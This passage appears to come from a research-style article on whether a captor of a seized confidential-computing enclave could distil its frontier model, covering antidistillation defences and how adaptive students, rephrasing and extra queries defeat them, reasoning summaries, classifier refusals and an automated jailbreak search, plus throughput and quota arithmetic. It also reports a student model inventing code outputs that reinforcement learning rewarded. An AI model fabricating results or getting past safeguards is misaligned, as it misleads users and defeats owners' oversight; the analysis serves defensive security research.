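| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 24.3 | 35.8 | 40.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 34.5 | 61.1 | 64.6 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 64.5 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 70.0 | 80.1 | 82.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 65.2 | 84.7 | 79.3 | – |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 2.2 | 19.8 | 24.3 | 30.5 |
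| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 16.1 | 36.6 | 64.7 | – |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 10.6 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 21.5 |

Reinforcement learning beat distillation for every student except Qwen2.5-Math, which often wrote Python code and then made up the code's output. Reinforcement learning made this behaviour more frequent because it often led to correct answers, while distillation removed it because the teacher's solutions contained no code.

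All five students that had both distillation and reinforcement learning did best with the two combined. Distilling first added more than six points to what Llama and Gemma got from reinforcement learning alone, but only 0.5 to 1.3 points for the three small Qwen students.

The 920-problem study in the previous section found the opposite, that distillation beats reinforcement learning. Both findings can be right, because the result depends on how good the reinforcement learning is. In a comparison of models with 32 billion weights, DeepSeek's distilled Qwen student solved 91.4% of the problems. One model trained by reinforcement learning solved 93.6%, and another, which had probably trained on questions that were too easy, solved 85.1%.

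### Why the order matters

Javaheri and colleagues also measured how often a student solved a problem at least once in up to 128 attempts. Distillation raised this figure more than reinforcement learning did, widening the range of problems the student could sometimes solve. Reinforcement learning improved single-attempt accuracy more, by making the student solve such problems reliably.

A student model with a 2% chance of solving a problem will usually fail on a single attempt, but it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning can then make the successful solution more likely, but if the chance is zero, there is never a success to reinforce.

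Distillation and reinforcement learning also reward different behaviour. Suppose a problem has two valid solutions and the teacher uses each half the time. One student uses the first solution 98% of the time, the second 1% of the time, and makes a mistake the remaining 1%. Another uses each solution 40% of the time and makes a mistake 20% of the time. If we treat each solution as a single token, the text-only loss from the previous section is 2.31 for the first student and 0.92 for the second. The second student therefore scores better under distillation because it often uses both of the teacher's solutions, even though it is wrong far more often. Reinforcement learning counts only correct answers, so the first student scores better, with 99% against 80%.

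This means a captor can make do with worse answers from the seized model. The answers only have to teach the student enough to solve a problem some of the time, and text that a defence has damaged might still do that.

### How antidistillation sampling works

In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) proposed deliberately damaging the teacher model's text. At each step, the teacher favours tokens that are plausible to a reader but likely to make a student worse if it trains on them.

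The defender doesn't know which student an attacker will use, so it tests tokens on a small stand-in called the proxy. Before serving any answers, it makes a second copy of the proxy and adjusts the copy's weights slightly in the direction that most harms its performance on a chosen set of problems. A token that the damaged copy finds more likely than the original does is one that would push a student in the same harmful direction. The teacher's score for each possible next token *a* is then:

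score(*a*) = log *p*(*a*) / *τ* + *λ* × *Δ*(*a*)

*Δ*(*a*) = (log *q*′(*a*) − log *q*(*a*)) / *ε*

Here *p*, *q* and *q*′ are the probabilities that the teacher, the proxy and the damaged copy give the token. The temperature is *τ*, the size of the damage is *ε*, and the strength of the defence is *λ*. The teacher picks each token with a probability proportional to the exponential of the token's score.

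For example, suppose the temperature is 1 and the teacher assigns probabilities of 60% and 40% to two possible next words. If the defence adds 0.8 to the second word's score, the probabilities become about 40% and 60%. Either word would have been reasonable, so a reader might not notice the change.

In one of Savani and colleagues' tests, the teacher kept an accuracy of 70% while its student ended up worse than it would have been without the teacher's answers. Making the teacher's word choices more random could harm the student as much, but only by cutting the teacher's accuracy to 20%. The proxy was a Qwen model and the student a Llama model, so the defender didn't need to know the student's model family.

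An owner could build this method into an enclave's serving code, along with both copies of the proxy.

### What remained after reinforcement learning

Javaheri and colleagues used a Qwen student with half a billion weights to test the method at three strengths, which cut the teacher's own performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. They repeated the two weaker strengths with a Llama student of 3 billion weights and a larger teacher. The table gives average scores on the same three mathematics tests.

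| Teacher's answers | Qwen, after distillation | Qwen, after reinforcement learning | Llama, after distillation | Llama, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None used | 24.3 | 40.3 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Unaltered | 38.0 | 40.6 | 18.5 | 27.9 |
| Altered, teacher loses 10% | 34.9 | 40.8 | 17.1 | 22.3 |
| Altered, teacher loses 30% | 30.7 | 41.3 | 14.0 | 21.4 |
| Altered, teacher loses 86% | 13.1 | 34.3 | – | – |

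Immediately after distillation, the defence appeared to work on the Qwen student, which scored up to seven points lower at the two weaker settings. Reinforcement learning then removed the whole difference. Only the strongest setting did lasting harm to the student, but it also cut the teacher's performance by 86%, which left the teacher of little use.

The Qwen averages are weaker evidence against the defence than they appear. Reinforcement learning alone brought this student to 40.3%, and the teacher's unaltered answers added only 0.3 points, so the defence had almost no gain to prevent. The Minerva test is more informative because unaltered answers made a larger difference, raising the final score from 36.9% to 39.4%. Students that learned from the two weaker kinds of altered answers still reached 39.3% and 39.2%.

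The Llama student gives the opposite result. Unaltered answers raised its score by 3.6 points, but altered ones left it two to three points lower than if it had used no teacher, so a captor with this student would have done better to ignore the enclave's altered answers. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that the student may have had a worse teacher, and accept that the defence can sometimes work.

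The Oxford researchers' main objection is that the defence makes the teacher less accurate. It had no noticeable effect on the Llama student until the teacher had lost about 10% of its accuracy, which they think is already too much for a commercial product. A model owner that feared a seizure might accept a larger loss than an ordinary provider would, but its customers would get worse answers even if no seizure ever happened.

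### Attackers that sort the answers

An attacker can weaken antidistillation sampling without reinforcement learning. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) treat the problem as a contest in which the teacher alters its answers and the student then decides how much to learn from each one. Their adaptive student gives more weight to solutions that seem likely to improve its results on a separate set of problems. It largely ignores useless solutions, such as one that breaks down into the repeated word "raiding".

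They also propose a cheaper defence called Product-of-Experts, which blends the teacher's probabilities with those of a small proxy:

*p*′(*a*) ∝ *p*(*a*)^(1−*γ*) × *q*(*a*)^*γ*

The blend suppresses outputs to which the teacher gives a much higher probability than the proxy does, on the theory that a student learns most from these. Suppose the teacher gives a clever step and a plain one 50% each, while the proxy gives the clever step only 2%. With *γ* at 0.65, the blended model takes the clever step about 7% of the time. Honest users also see it less often, and the loss could be severe for a frontier model, because customers pay for it to do things that small models can't.

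On GSM8K, the teacher and its students solved these percentages of the problems:

| Defence | Teacher | Student that weights answers equally | Adaptive student | Time to generate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87 | 57 | 57 | 1× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82 | 34 | 52 | 2.93× |
| Product-of-Experts | 82 | 39 | 49 | 1.64× |

Against the adaptive student, antidistillation sampling lowered the teacher's score by five points and the student's by only five. Product-of-Experts did slightly better while lowering the teacher's score less, and an AI judge rated its reasoning easier to check. On MATH, a harder set of problems, the adaptive student also recovered much of the performance it had lost to the defences. Allouah and colleagues regard these results as the least an adaptive attacker could achieve, because their student made no extra queries and didn't rewrite any answers.

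Extra queries also help the attacker. Libon and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling with 5,231 GSM8K questions. Deleting repeated passages from the answers was enough to recover much of the student's lost accuracy. When they also let the attacker ask again after a wrong answer, with a limit of twice as many queries as questions, the three weakest of the defence's five settings had almost no effect. The two stronger settings made the teacher wrong more often, so an honest user would also have to ask again. At those settings, an attacker limited to the number of queries an honest user would need still recovered nearly all of the student's accuracy.

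A captor could easily ask each of the 5,231 questions twice. At 500 tokens an answer, that takes about 5.2 million tokens, or 0.1% of the 5 billion left in the earlier quota example. The owner can at least leave out prefill, which raised the student's accuracy by about another five points when used to supply just the first word of each answer.

### Newer ways of altering the text

Other researchers have tried to make altered reasoning more harmful to students or less annoying to users. The method in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) rewrites the reasoning after the teacher has finished it. It reduced students' scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, to about 10%, close to random guessing. Allouah and colleagues found that rewriting can considerably reduce the quality of the reasoning.

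*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a defence that changes only a few influential passages, which makes it harder for a distiller to detect. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) describes one meant to keep the reasoning fluent, and argues that the teacher's accuracy is too narrow a measure of how much a defence degrades the model for its users. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) uses stylistic changes. One of its prompts tells the model to begin each solution by briefly analysing something unrelated, such as cookery or music theory, then discard that analysis and solve the problem.

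Javaheri and colleagues doubt that disguises of this kind can last. Research has shown that watermarks, hidden patterns that identify AI-written text, often disappear when someone rephrases the text. A captor could have its own model rephrase every answer or cut out the digressions, and the enclave could not detect this. The Oxford team also found no earlier study of distillation attacks that had trained its student models with reinforcement learning before testing a defence, so the published results for most of these methods may be too favourable.

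### Summaries in place of reasoning

Commercial developers mostly rely on a simpler defence: hiding the model's reasoning and showing a summary. Anthropic now also summarises some of the text its models write between tool uses. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, shortens any such passage of 50 to 500 tokens. When Anthropic trained student models on real transcripts, the summaries clearly reduced the students' gains in programming and hacking, but results in biology were mixed. The company described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them. Javaheri and colleagues point out that this evaluation also stopped before reinforcement learning.

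The Oxford researchers first tested summaries with open models, where they could compare students trained on the teacher's full reasoning with students trained on approximate reasoning rebuilt from summaries and final answers. The students were Llama 3.2 models with 3 billion weights. The table shows their scores after reinforcement learning, including a second round of distillation and practice on harder questions.

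| What the student learned from | Harder tests, round one | GSM8K, round one | Harder tests, round two | GSM8K, round two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 16.1 | 40.7 | – | – |
| Full reasoning | 21.5 | 48.7 | 24.3 | 48.4 |
| Rebuilt reasoning | 21.8 | 36.7 | 22.1 | 49.0 |

On the harder tests, rebuilt reasoning was as useful as the original after one round. The summaries still gave some protection, since the student trained on rebuilt reasoning was 12 points behind the one trained on the original on GSM8K after the first round, and about two points behind on the harder tests after the second. The benefit of the rebuilt reasoning came from the information in the summaries, because a student trained on solutions the rebuilding model wrote without them gained nothing after reinforcement learning.

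The team then tested three commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6, using summaries that any customer can get. For Claude and GPT, it also obtained the full reasoning through a flaw that it reported to the companies. After reinforcement learning, students trained on rebuilt reasoning did about as well as students trained on full reasoning. The team could not make this comparison for Gemini because Google had already fixed the flaw. All three companies approved publication of the results.

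These tests show that summaries leak useful reasoning, but they give little evidence of how much a captor could learn from a frontier model. After reinforcement learning, the student averaged 29.1% with Claude's full reasoning and 28.8% with GPT's. The open Qwen teacher, with only 14 billion weights, had brought the same student to 30.5%. The student was evidently too small to use whatever made the commercial models better, so a summary that hid the most advanced parts of their reasoning might not have affected its score.

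Javaheri and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They lacked the computing power to put students of more than 3 billion weights through both kinds of training, and every test was in mathematics. They avoided the developers' most capable models, partly for safety reasons. The results on summaries rest on a single student model, because Qwen students ended up the same whether or not they had learned from a teacher first, and the Gemma and Falcon students were too weak to begin with. The researchers expect similar results for larger models and for agents that write software, but haven't tested either.

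Mathematics also suits reinforcement learning especially well, because a program can check the answers. Damage from a defended teacher might last longer in subjects without such checks, though nobody has measured this.

### Summaries inside an enclave

An owner that wanted an enclave to return summaries of the model's reasoning would have to run the summarising model inside the enclave too. If the summariser ran on the host's machines, the full reasoning would have to leave the enclave, and a captor could record it.

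The owner could also return only the final answer, without a summary, but the captor could still ask for a worked solution. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a mathematician who wants a proof. An attacker may send the same request, and leaving out steps would make the proof less useful to both. They conclude that a defence applied to one answer at a time probably can't stop distillation if the answer has to remain useful.

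They recommend looking for patterns across many related queries instead, but a captor that sends every query can choose queries that avoid those patterns.

### Refusals by subject

Javaheri and colleagues make an exception for defences that cover a single subject. A developer can block most requests about hacking, for example, without making the model worse at anything else. The safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation. Zhipu gave up on Fable because of the cybersecurity safeguards.

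These refusals don't all come from the model's weights. Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of the same model. Fable is on general sale, while Mythos is available only by invitation. According to ai.rud.is, their weights are identical, but Fable has broader blocking classifiers. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the next versions, describes the same arrangement. If the classifiers ran on the host, a captor that bypassed them would have something close to Mythos, so they have to be in the measured image.

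According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, when one of Fable 5's classifiers detects a forbidden request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user can see the switch. After complaints, Anthropic also made its hidden safeguards against building competing models visible within 48 hours. An enclave that switched models in the same way would need room for a second model, which the captor could also query. Simply refusing would take fewer resources and give the captor less to copy. However, if the captor can see either response, it can tell which requests the classifier catches, which helps it look for ones that get through.

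Refusing to answer questions about a subject doesn't fully prevent a student model from becoming good at it. Anthropic found in its own experiments that distilling a frontier model can help produce dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the collected answers contain little about either. General reasoning carries over from one subject to another. A captor could distil the model's reasoning from mathematics and ordinary programming, which the enclave has to allow, and then train the student on hacking exercises.

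The refusals would also lack the updates that developers make in normal service. For example, Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for breaking its cybersecurity rules, then updated its classifiers and extended its other detection methods to cover the warning signs it found.

The captor could search for weaknesses itself. Javaheri and colleagues mention an automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which uses large numbers of queries to find prompts that get past a model's safeguards. In a seized enclave, nobody would interrupt such a search before the licence expired or the quota ran out.

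The operator could also wait for others to publish weaknesses that the developer had already fixed elsewhere. Deployed models can miss fixes even when nobody has cut a connection. At the time of the Oxford tests, Google had fixed a flaw that exposed hidden reasoning, but the same flaw still affected the Claude and GPT models that the team reached through Microsoft's Azure cloud.

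## A worked example: one seized rack left running

The examples so far have used a hypothetical enclave that generates 5,000 tokens a second, but published speed tests allow a more realistic estimate. Suppose a hostile operator seizes nine servers with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs each, 72 in all, and leaves them running a large model. Each server is a separate enclave because NVIDIA supports confidential computing across at most eight linked GPUs on B200 and B300 servers. NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin racks extend this protection across all 72 GPUs in a rack, and VentureBeat describes them as the first rack-scale platform to offer it.

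We assume for now that the serving code has no licence check or query quota, and that the captor has enough prompts to keep every GPU busy all day.

### Tokens per day

The rack's daily output is:

tokens per day = *G* × *r* × (1 − *o*) × *u* × 86,400

*G* is the number of GPUs, *r* is the number of tokens each GPU generates per second without confidential mode, *o* is the share of speed lost to confidential mode, and *u* is the share of the day the GPUs are busy (here 1). A day has 86,400 seconds.

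MLPerf Inference, a suite of industry speed tests, provides a value for *r*. In the version 6.1 results that NVIDIA lists, a server with eight B200s generated 58,913 tokens a second running DeepSeek-R1, or 7,364 per GPU. This was the offline test, which sets no limit on how long each answer takes, so it suits a captor that is building a dataset and doesn't mind waiting.

A one-server result also fits the example better than results from the larger systems on the list. Some of those systems join several racks over a network and normally use RDMA to transfer data directly between GPUs in different servers. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that confidential mode blocks RDMA.

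If confidential mode reduces speed by 5%, the 72 GPUs produce 72 × 7,364 × 0.95 × 86,400, or about 43.5 billion tokens a day. At an assumed 5,000 output tokens per exchange, that is 8.7 million exchanges a day. The rack would take about 44 hours to match the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted in February 2026.

DeepSeek-R1 is probably faster to run than a frontier model, because it uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token and a closed model may use many more. A cautious estimate is 1,000 tokens a second per GPU after all losses. At that rate the rack produces 6.2 billion tokens, or 1.24 million exchanges, a day, and it would take the rack 13 days to reach 16 million exchanges. The rest of this section works out both the benchmark and cautious cases, which differ by a factor of seven.

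### How much confidential mode slows the rack

The 5% loss figure comes from Asad and Grunseid, who ran the same models on the same eight B200s with confidential mode on and off. With MiniMax-M2.7, which has 229 billion weights, the loss levelled off at about 5% once the server was handling 64 requests at a time, and a captor would send at least that many.

Almost all the slowdown from confidential mode comes from encrypting traffic between the processor and the GPUs, or between GPUs. The arithmetic inside a GPU is barely affected. Asad and Grunseid found that each command from the processor to a GPU took about 12 microseconds longer. In one test with the serving program vLLM, the processor sent about 185 commands for every step of text generation. This lengthened each step from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds and cut the output by a third, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens a second.

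Better software removes most of this loss. It can record a long series of commands once and replay the series with a single command. It can also use a separate worker to collect each finished token, so the scheduler doesn't have to wait. With both changes, the loss on a single GPU fell below 1%. Traffic between GPUs still has to be encrypted, which accounts for most of the remaining loss on an eight-GPU server.

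Other measurements vary widely, mainly because of the software. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) found that the delay between tokens on B300s grew by about 1% with the best-adapted serving program and by 30% to more than 100% with an unadapted one. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) measured throughput losses of 13% to 27% on Blackwell hardware.

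Tests on the older H100 have given conflicting results for large batches, which a captor would use. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a loss of 4% to 8% that shrank as batches grew. Biderman, Narayan and Ré, in *Mind the Trust Gap*, found almost no loss on average for a model with 32 billion weights, but significantly larger losses at batch sizes of 32 and above.

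The captor can't install the faster software or any later updates, because the serving program is part of the measured image. A seized enclave would stay at the speed it had on the day of the takeover. NVIDIA reports that six months of software updates made its GB300 racks up to 2.7 times faster at running DeepSeek-R1.

### How the answer changes with the assumptions

The table varies the hardware, the software or the model and keeps the rest of the calculation the same. Every row has 72 GPUs and a 5% loss to confidential mode unless otherwise stated.

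| Assumption | Tokens per GPU per second, before losses | Tokens a day | Time for 16 million exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark case: DeepSeek-R1 on B200s | 7,364 | 43.5 billion | 1.8 days |
| The same, with unadapted software that loses 35% | 7,364 | 29.8 billion | 2.7 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 on B300s | 8,567 | 50.6 billion | 1.6 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 on a Vera Rubin rack | 16,435 | 97.1 billion | 20 hours |
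| DeepSeek-R1 on GB300s, set up for very quick answers | 3,612 | 21.3 billion | 3.7 days |
| Cautious case | 1,000, after losses | 6.2 billion | 13 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B on GB300s | 271 | 1.6 billion | 50 days |
| DeepSeek with very long prompts on GB300s | 226 | 1.3 billion | 60 days |

The choice of model matters far more than the overhead. Llama 3.1 405B has fewer weights than DeepSeek-R1 but uses all of them for every token, and in the version 6.0 tests it ran about 36 times slower on the same type of chip. Prompt length matters almost as much. An agent that reads a large program before changing a few lines makes the GPUs process far more text than it writes, so a captor collecting agentic work could end up near the bottom of the table. The last row uses a peak speed that Wccftech reported from tests by LMSYS, a group that develops serving software.

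The Vera Rubin result is a preview submission, and the 5% loss is a guess for that hardware. The GB300 rows show chip speed and don't mean that 72 chips could run as a single enclave.

The row for quick answers comes from a test that allows 15 milliseconds per token. To meet this limit, a server must handle fewer requests at once, which cuts total output by more than half. The maximum number of simultaneous requests is normally set in the serving code, so an owner that fixed it at a low value in the measured image to keep answers fast would also reduce a captor's total output.

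The time needed is proportional to the number of tokens per exchange, assumed here to be 5,000. If the captor wanted 16 million short answers of 500 tokens, the rack would need about four hours in the benchmark case and 31 hours in the cautious one. For 16 million agentic tasks of 50,000 tokens each, it would need 18 days or 129 days. If the GPUs were busy only half the time, each of these figures would double.

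### How long the hardware lasts

At 129 days, hardware failures start to matter. If the model owner refuses every new key release, each enclave can run only until a fault or a power cut destroys its key.

The most widely used failure figures come from Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100 GPUs, or one for every 2,112 GPU-days. At that rate, a server with eight GPUs would run for 264 days on average before an interruption, and a single enclave with 72 GPUs would run for 29 days.

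A second Meta study found a similar range for eight-GPU servers. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, reported about 6.5 failures per thousand server-days in one cluster of older A100 GPUs and 2.3 in another. These rates imply that a server runs for an average of 154 days before failing in the first cluster and 427 days in the second.

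If the risk of failure stays constant and the nine servers fail independently, with an average life of 264 days, about eight would still be running after a month, six after three months and two after a year. Together they would provide about 2,376 server-days, enough for 1.6 trillion tokens in the cautious case or 11.5 trillion in the benchmark case.

A single enclave spanning all 72 GPUs would produce only a ninth as much, or about 180 billion and 1.3 trillion tokens, because the first failure anywhere would stop the whole rack. This gives an owner worried about seizure a reason to prefer large enclaves. But the same faults would also stop the whole rack for honest customers, who would then have to wait for a new key release.

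Training interruptions are an imperfect guide to how long an enclave would last. Meta's GPUs all worked on one job, so a fault anywhere could stop all of them. The 419 interruptions included 54 software bugs and 35 faults in network switches and cables, which might not affect a server running its own copy of a model. Leaving them out raises the average life of an eight-GPU server to about 335 days. Some of the other faults might also have been fixable without shutting down the server.

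Several differences would shorten an enclave's life instead. Meta had technicians, spare parts and planned maintenance, whereas a captor can't service anything that requires turning a server off. New chips may fail more often than the H100, and the risk may rise as unserviced parts wear out. Asad and Grunseid noticed that GPUs in confidential mode sometimes ran slowly after earlier jobs had left them in a bad state. They treated this as a measurement problem and fixed it by rebooting, which a captor can't do without losing the key.

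A power cut that outlasted the batteries would end all nine enclaves at once, and the owner's government might be able to cause one. The captor would need to keep the rack powered without a break for months. In NVIDIA's tests of confidential mode, each B300 could draw up to 1,100 watts, so 72 GPUs could use up to 79 kilowatts, not counting processors, networking and cooling.

### Which crashes destroy the key

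A crash is final if it erases the key, because the captor can't get another. A power cut, a crash of the host machine and a forced shutdown of the virtual machine all erase it.

If the serving program crashes but the virtual machine around it keeps running, the virtual machine may still hold the key. If it does, it can restart the program and reload the weights without contacting anyone. Asad and Grunseid measured transfers of about 10 gigabytes a second to each GPU in confidential mode. At one byte per weight, eight GPUs could receive all of DeepSeek-R1 in under ten seconds, though reading and decrypting the file might take longer.

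A faulty GPU could lead to either outcome. The fault might erase that GPU's share of the weights and end its encrypted connection to the processor while the virtual machine kept the key. The enclave could then recover if its software could reset the GPU, attest it again and reload the weights. If the reset required rebooting the whole server, the key would be lost.

The enclave could survive even a permanent GPU failure. Asad and Grunseid ran MiniMax-M2.7 on four GPUs and got 94% of the output they got from eight. An image that could fall back to four GPUs would survive several failures, provided the model fit in their memory. This would help an honest customer, but it would also let a captor run the enclave for much longer than the estimated 264 days.

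An owner can make more crashes final by having the image erase the key right after loading the weights. Every restart of the serving program would then need the owner's approval. Serving programs crash for ordinary reasons, so customers at a site with a poor connection would lose service more often.

### Training, prompts and checking

The captor may be unable to use everything the rack produces, because it needs separate chips to train the student. At the training cost and chip speed assumed earlier, one pass through each day's output would take the following number of chips a full day:

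| Student | Cautious case | Benchmark case |
|---|---|---|
| Uses 32 billion weights per token | 28 chips | 193 chips |
| Uses a trillion weights per token | 860 chips | 6,000 chips |

In the cautious case, a captor with only a few dozen chips of its own could train a small student on the answers as fast as they arrived. In the benchmark case it would have to discard most of the answers or store them for later. Text takes up little space, so the captor could collect answers for as long as the enclaves lasted and then train the student somewhere else.

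Prompts are harder to accumulate. Even in the cautious case, the rack would answer more prompts in its first day than there are examples in DeepSeek's distillation dataset, which has roughly 800,000. If the captor asked every question eight times, keeping the rack busy would still take 155,000 new questions a day in the cautious case and 1.1 million in the benchmark case. The seized model could write them itself, and a 200-token question would add only 4% to a 5,000-token exchange. But a model asked for millions of questions tends to repeat itself, and the student learns less from each near-copy than from a new question.

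The captor also needs computers to check the answers. If testing one piece of software took a minute on one processor core, checking every exchange would occupy about 860 cores in the cautious case and 6,000 in the benchmark case. Large software projects can take much longer to test. If the seized model graded answers that a program can't check, the grading would use some of the rack's output.

These limits make the trillion-token totals less alarming than they appear. A student model might need only the first few billion well-chosen tokens to learn most of what it could about a skill from the seized model. If so, the captor would have what it wanted within days, and hardware failures would hardly matter.

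### A teacher that stops improving

The seized model also falls behind newer ones. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If that rate continued, a model that was the world's best when it was seized would be about one point behind after 29 days and ten points behind after 264 days.

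The captor could instead download an open-weight model. Suppose the best open-weight models are six months behind the frontier, or seven points at Epoch's rate, and improve just as quickly. Six months after the seizure, one of them would be as good as the seized model, and the captor could use it as a teacher or adopt it outright. By then the nine enclaves would have produced about half of their expected lifetime output, so in the cautious case they would yield roughly 800 billion useful tokens before their model was out of date. A single 72-GPU enclave would almost certainly have failed long before then.

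The six-month lag is an assumption, and a single index hides differences between skills. The seized model might remain the best available teacher for a subject that open-weight models handle badly or that their developers deliberately left out. A hostile government might also want the seized model to study how a particular developer's products behave, and the model's age wouldn't matter for that.

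The captor has a reason to hurry because the seized model is ageing. The captor will probably build its student model from an open-weight model, and each new release is a better starting point with less left to gain from the seized model. The captor can reuse its stored answers on the new release, but it has to pay for the training again.

### The same rack with a quota or a licence

Now suppose the serving code limits use. In the cautious case, honest customers who used a fifth of the rack's capacity would need about 1.2 billion tokens a day. The owner allows 1.5 billion a day across the nine enclaves, to leave room for busy days. The owner can issue this allowance daily or as 45 billion tokens a month. Alternatively, the owner sets no quota and requires a signed licence renewal every 24 hours.

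The table shows the most a captor could collect if the owner learned of the takeover immediately and approved nothing further. The unlimited rows give averages, because those totals depend on when the hardware fails.

| Limit in the serving code | Cautious case | Benchmark case |
|---|---|---|
| None, nine separate enclaves | 1.6 trillion | 11.5 trillion |
| None, one enclave with 72 GPUs | 180 billion | 1.3 trillion |
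| 24-hour licence, renewed just before the takeover | 6.2 billion | 43.5 billion |
| Monthly quota, half used at the takeover | 22.5 billion | 22.5 billion |
| Daily quota, issued just before the takeover | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |

Faster hardware increases what a captor can collect under a licence but not under a quota. The captor would use up the daily quota in about six hours (cautious case) or 50 minutes (benchmark case), but would have 300,000 exchanges of 5,000 tokens either way. An owner who sets a quota therefore doesn't have to predict how fast the rack will run or how long it will last.

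A 24-hour licence offers less protection than it seems to, because the hardware is so fast. In the cautious case, the captor could collect 6.2 billion tokens, more than the 4.3 billion DeepSeek used to train its six distilled students. In the benchmark case, it could collect ten times DeepSeek's amount. To keep a captor below 4.3 billion tokens, the licence could last no more than about 16 hours in the cautious case and a little over two hours in the benchmark case. But a two-hour licence would turn many ordinary network faults into outages.

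If the takeover goes unnoticed and approvals continue, each extra day gives the captor 6.2 to 43.5 billion tokens under the licence, but only 1.5 billion under the daily quota. An owner could use both limits so that a captor couldn't save unused tokens.

The quota figures hold only if a crash can't reset the count. A count held only in the serving program's memory disappears when that program crashes. If the virtual machine still has the key, it could start the program again with a full quota. If the captor found a request that crashes the program, it could send that request whenever the tokens ran out. In the benchmark case, one crash every 50 minutes on each server would raise the captor's daily total from 1.5 billion tokens to nearly 43.5 billion. The owner can prevent this by keeping the count in a separate program inside the virtual machine and shutting the whole machine down if that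 program stops.
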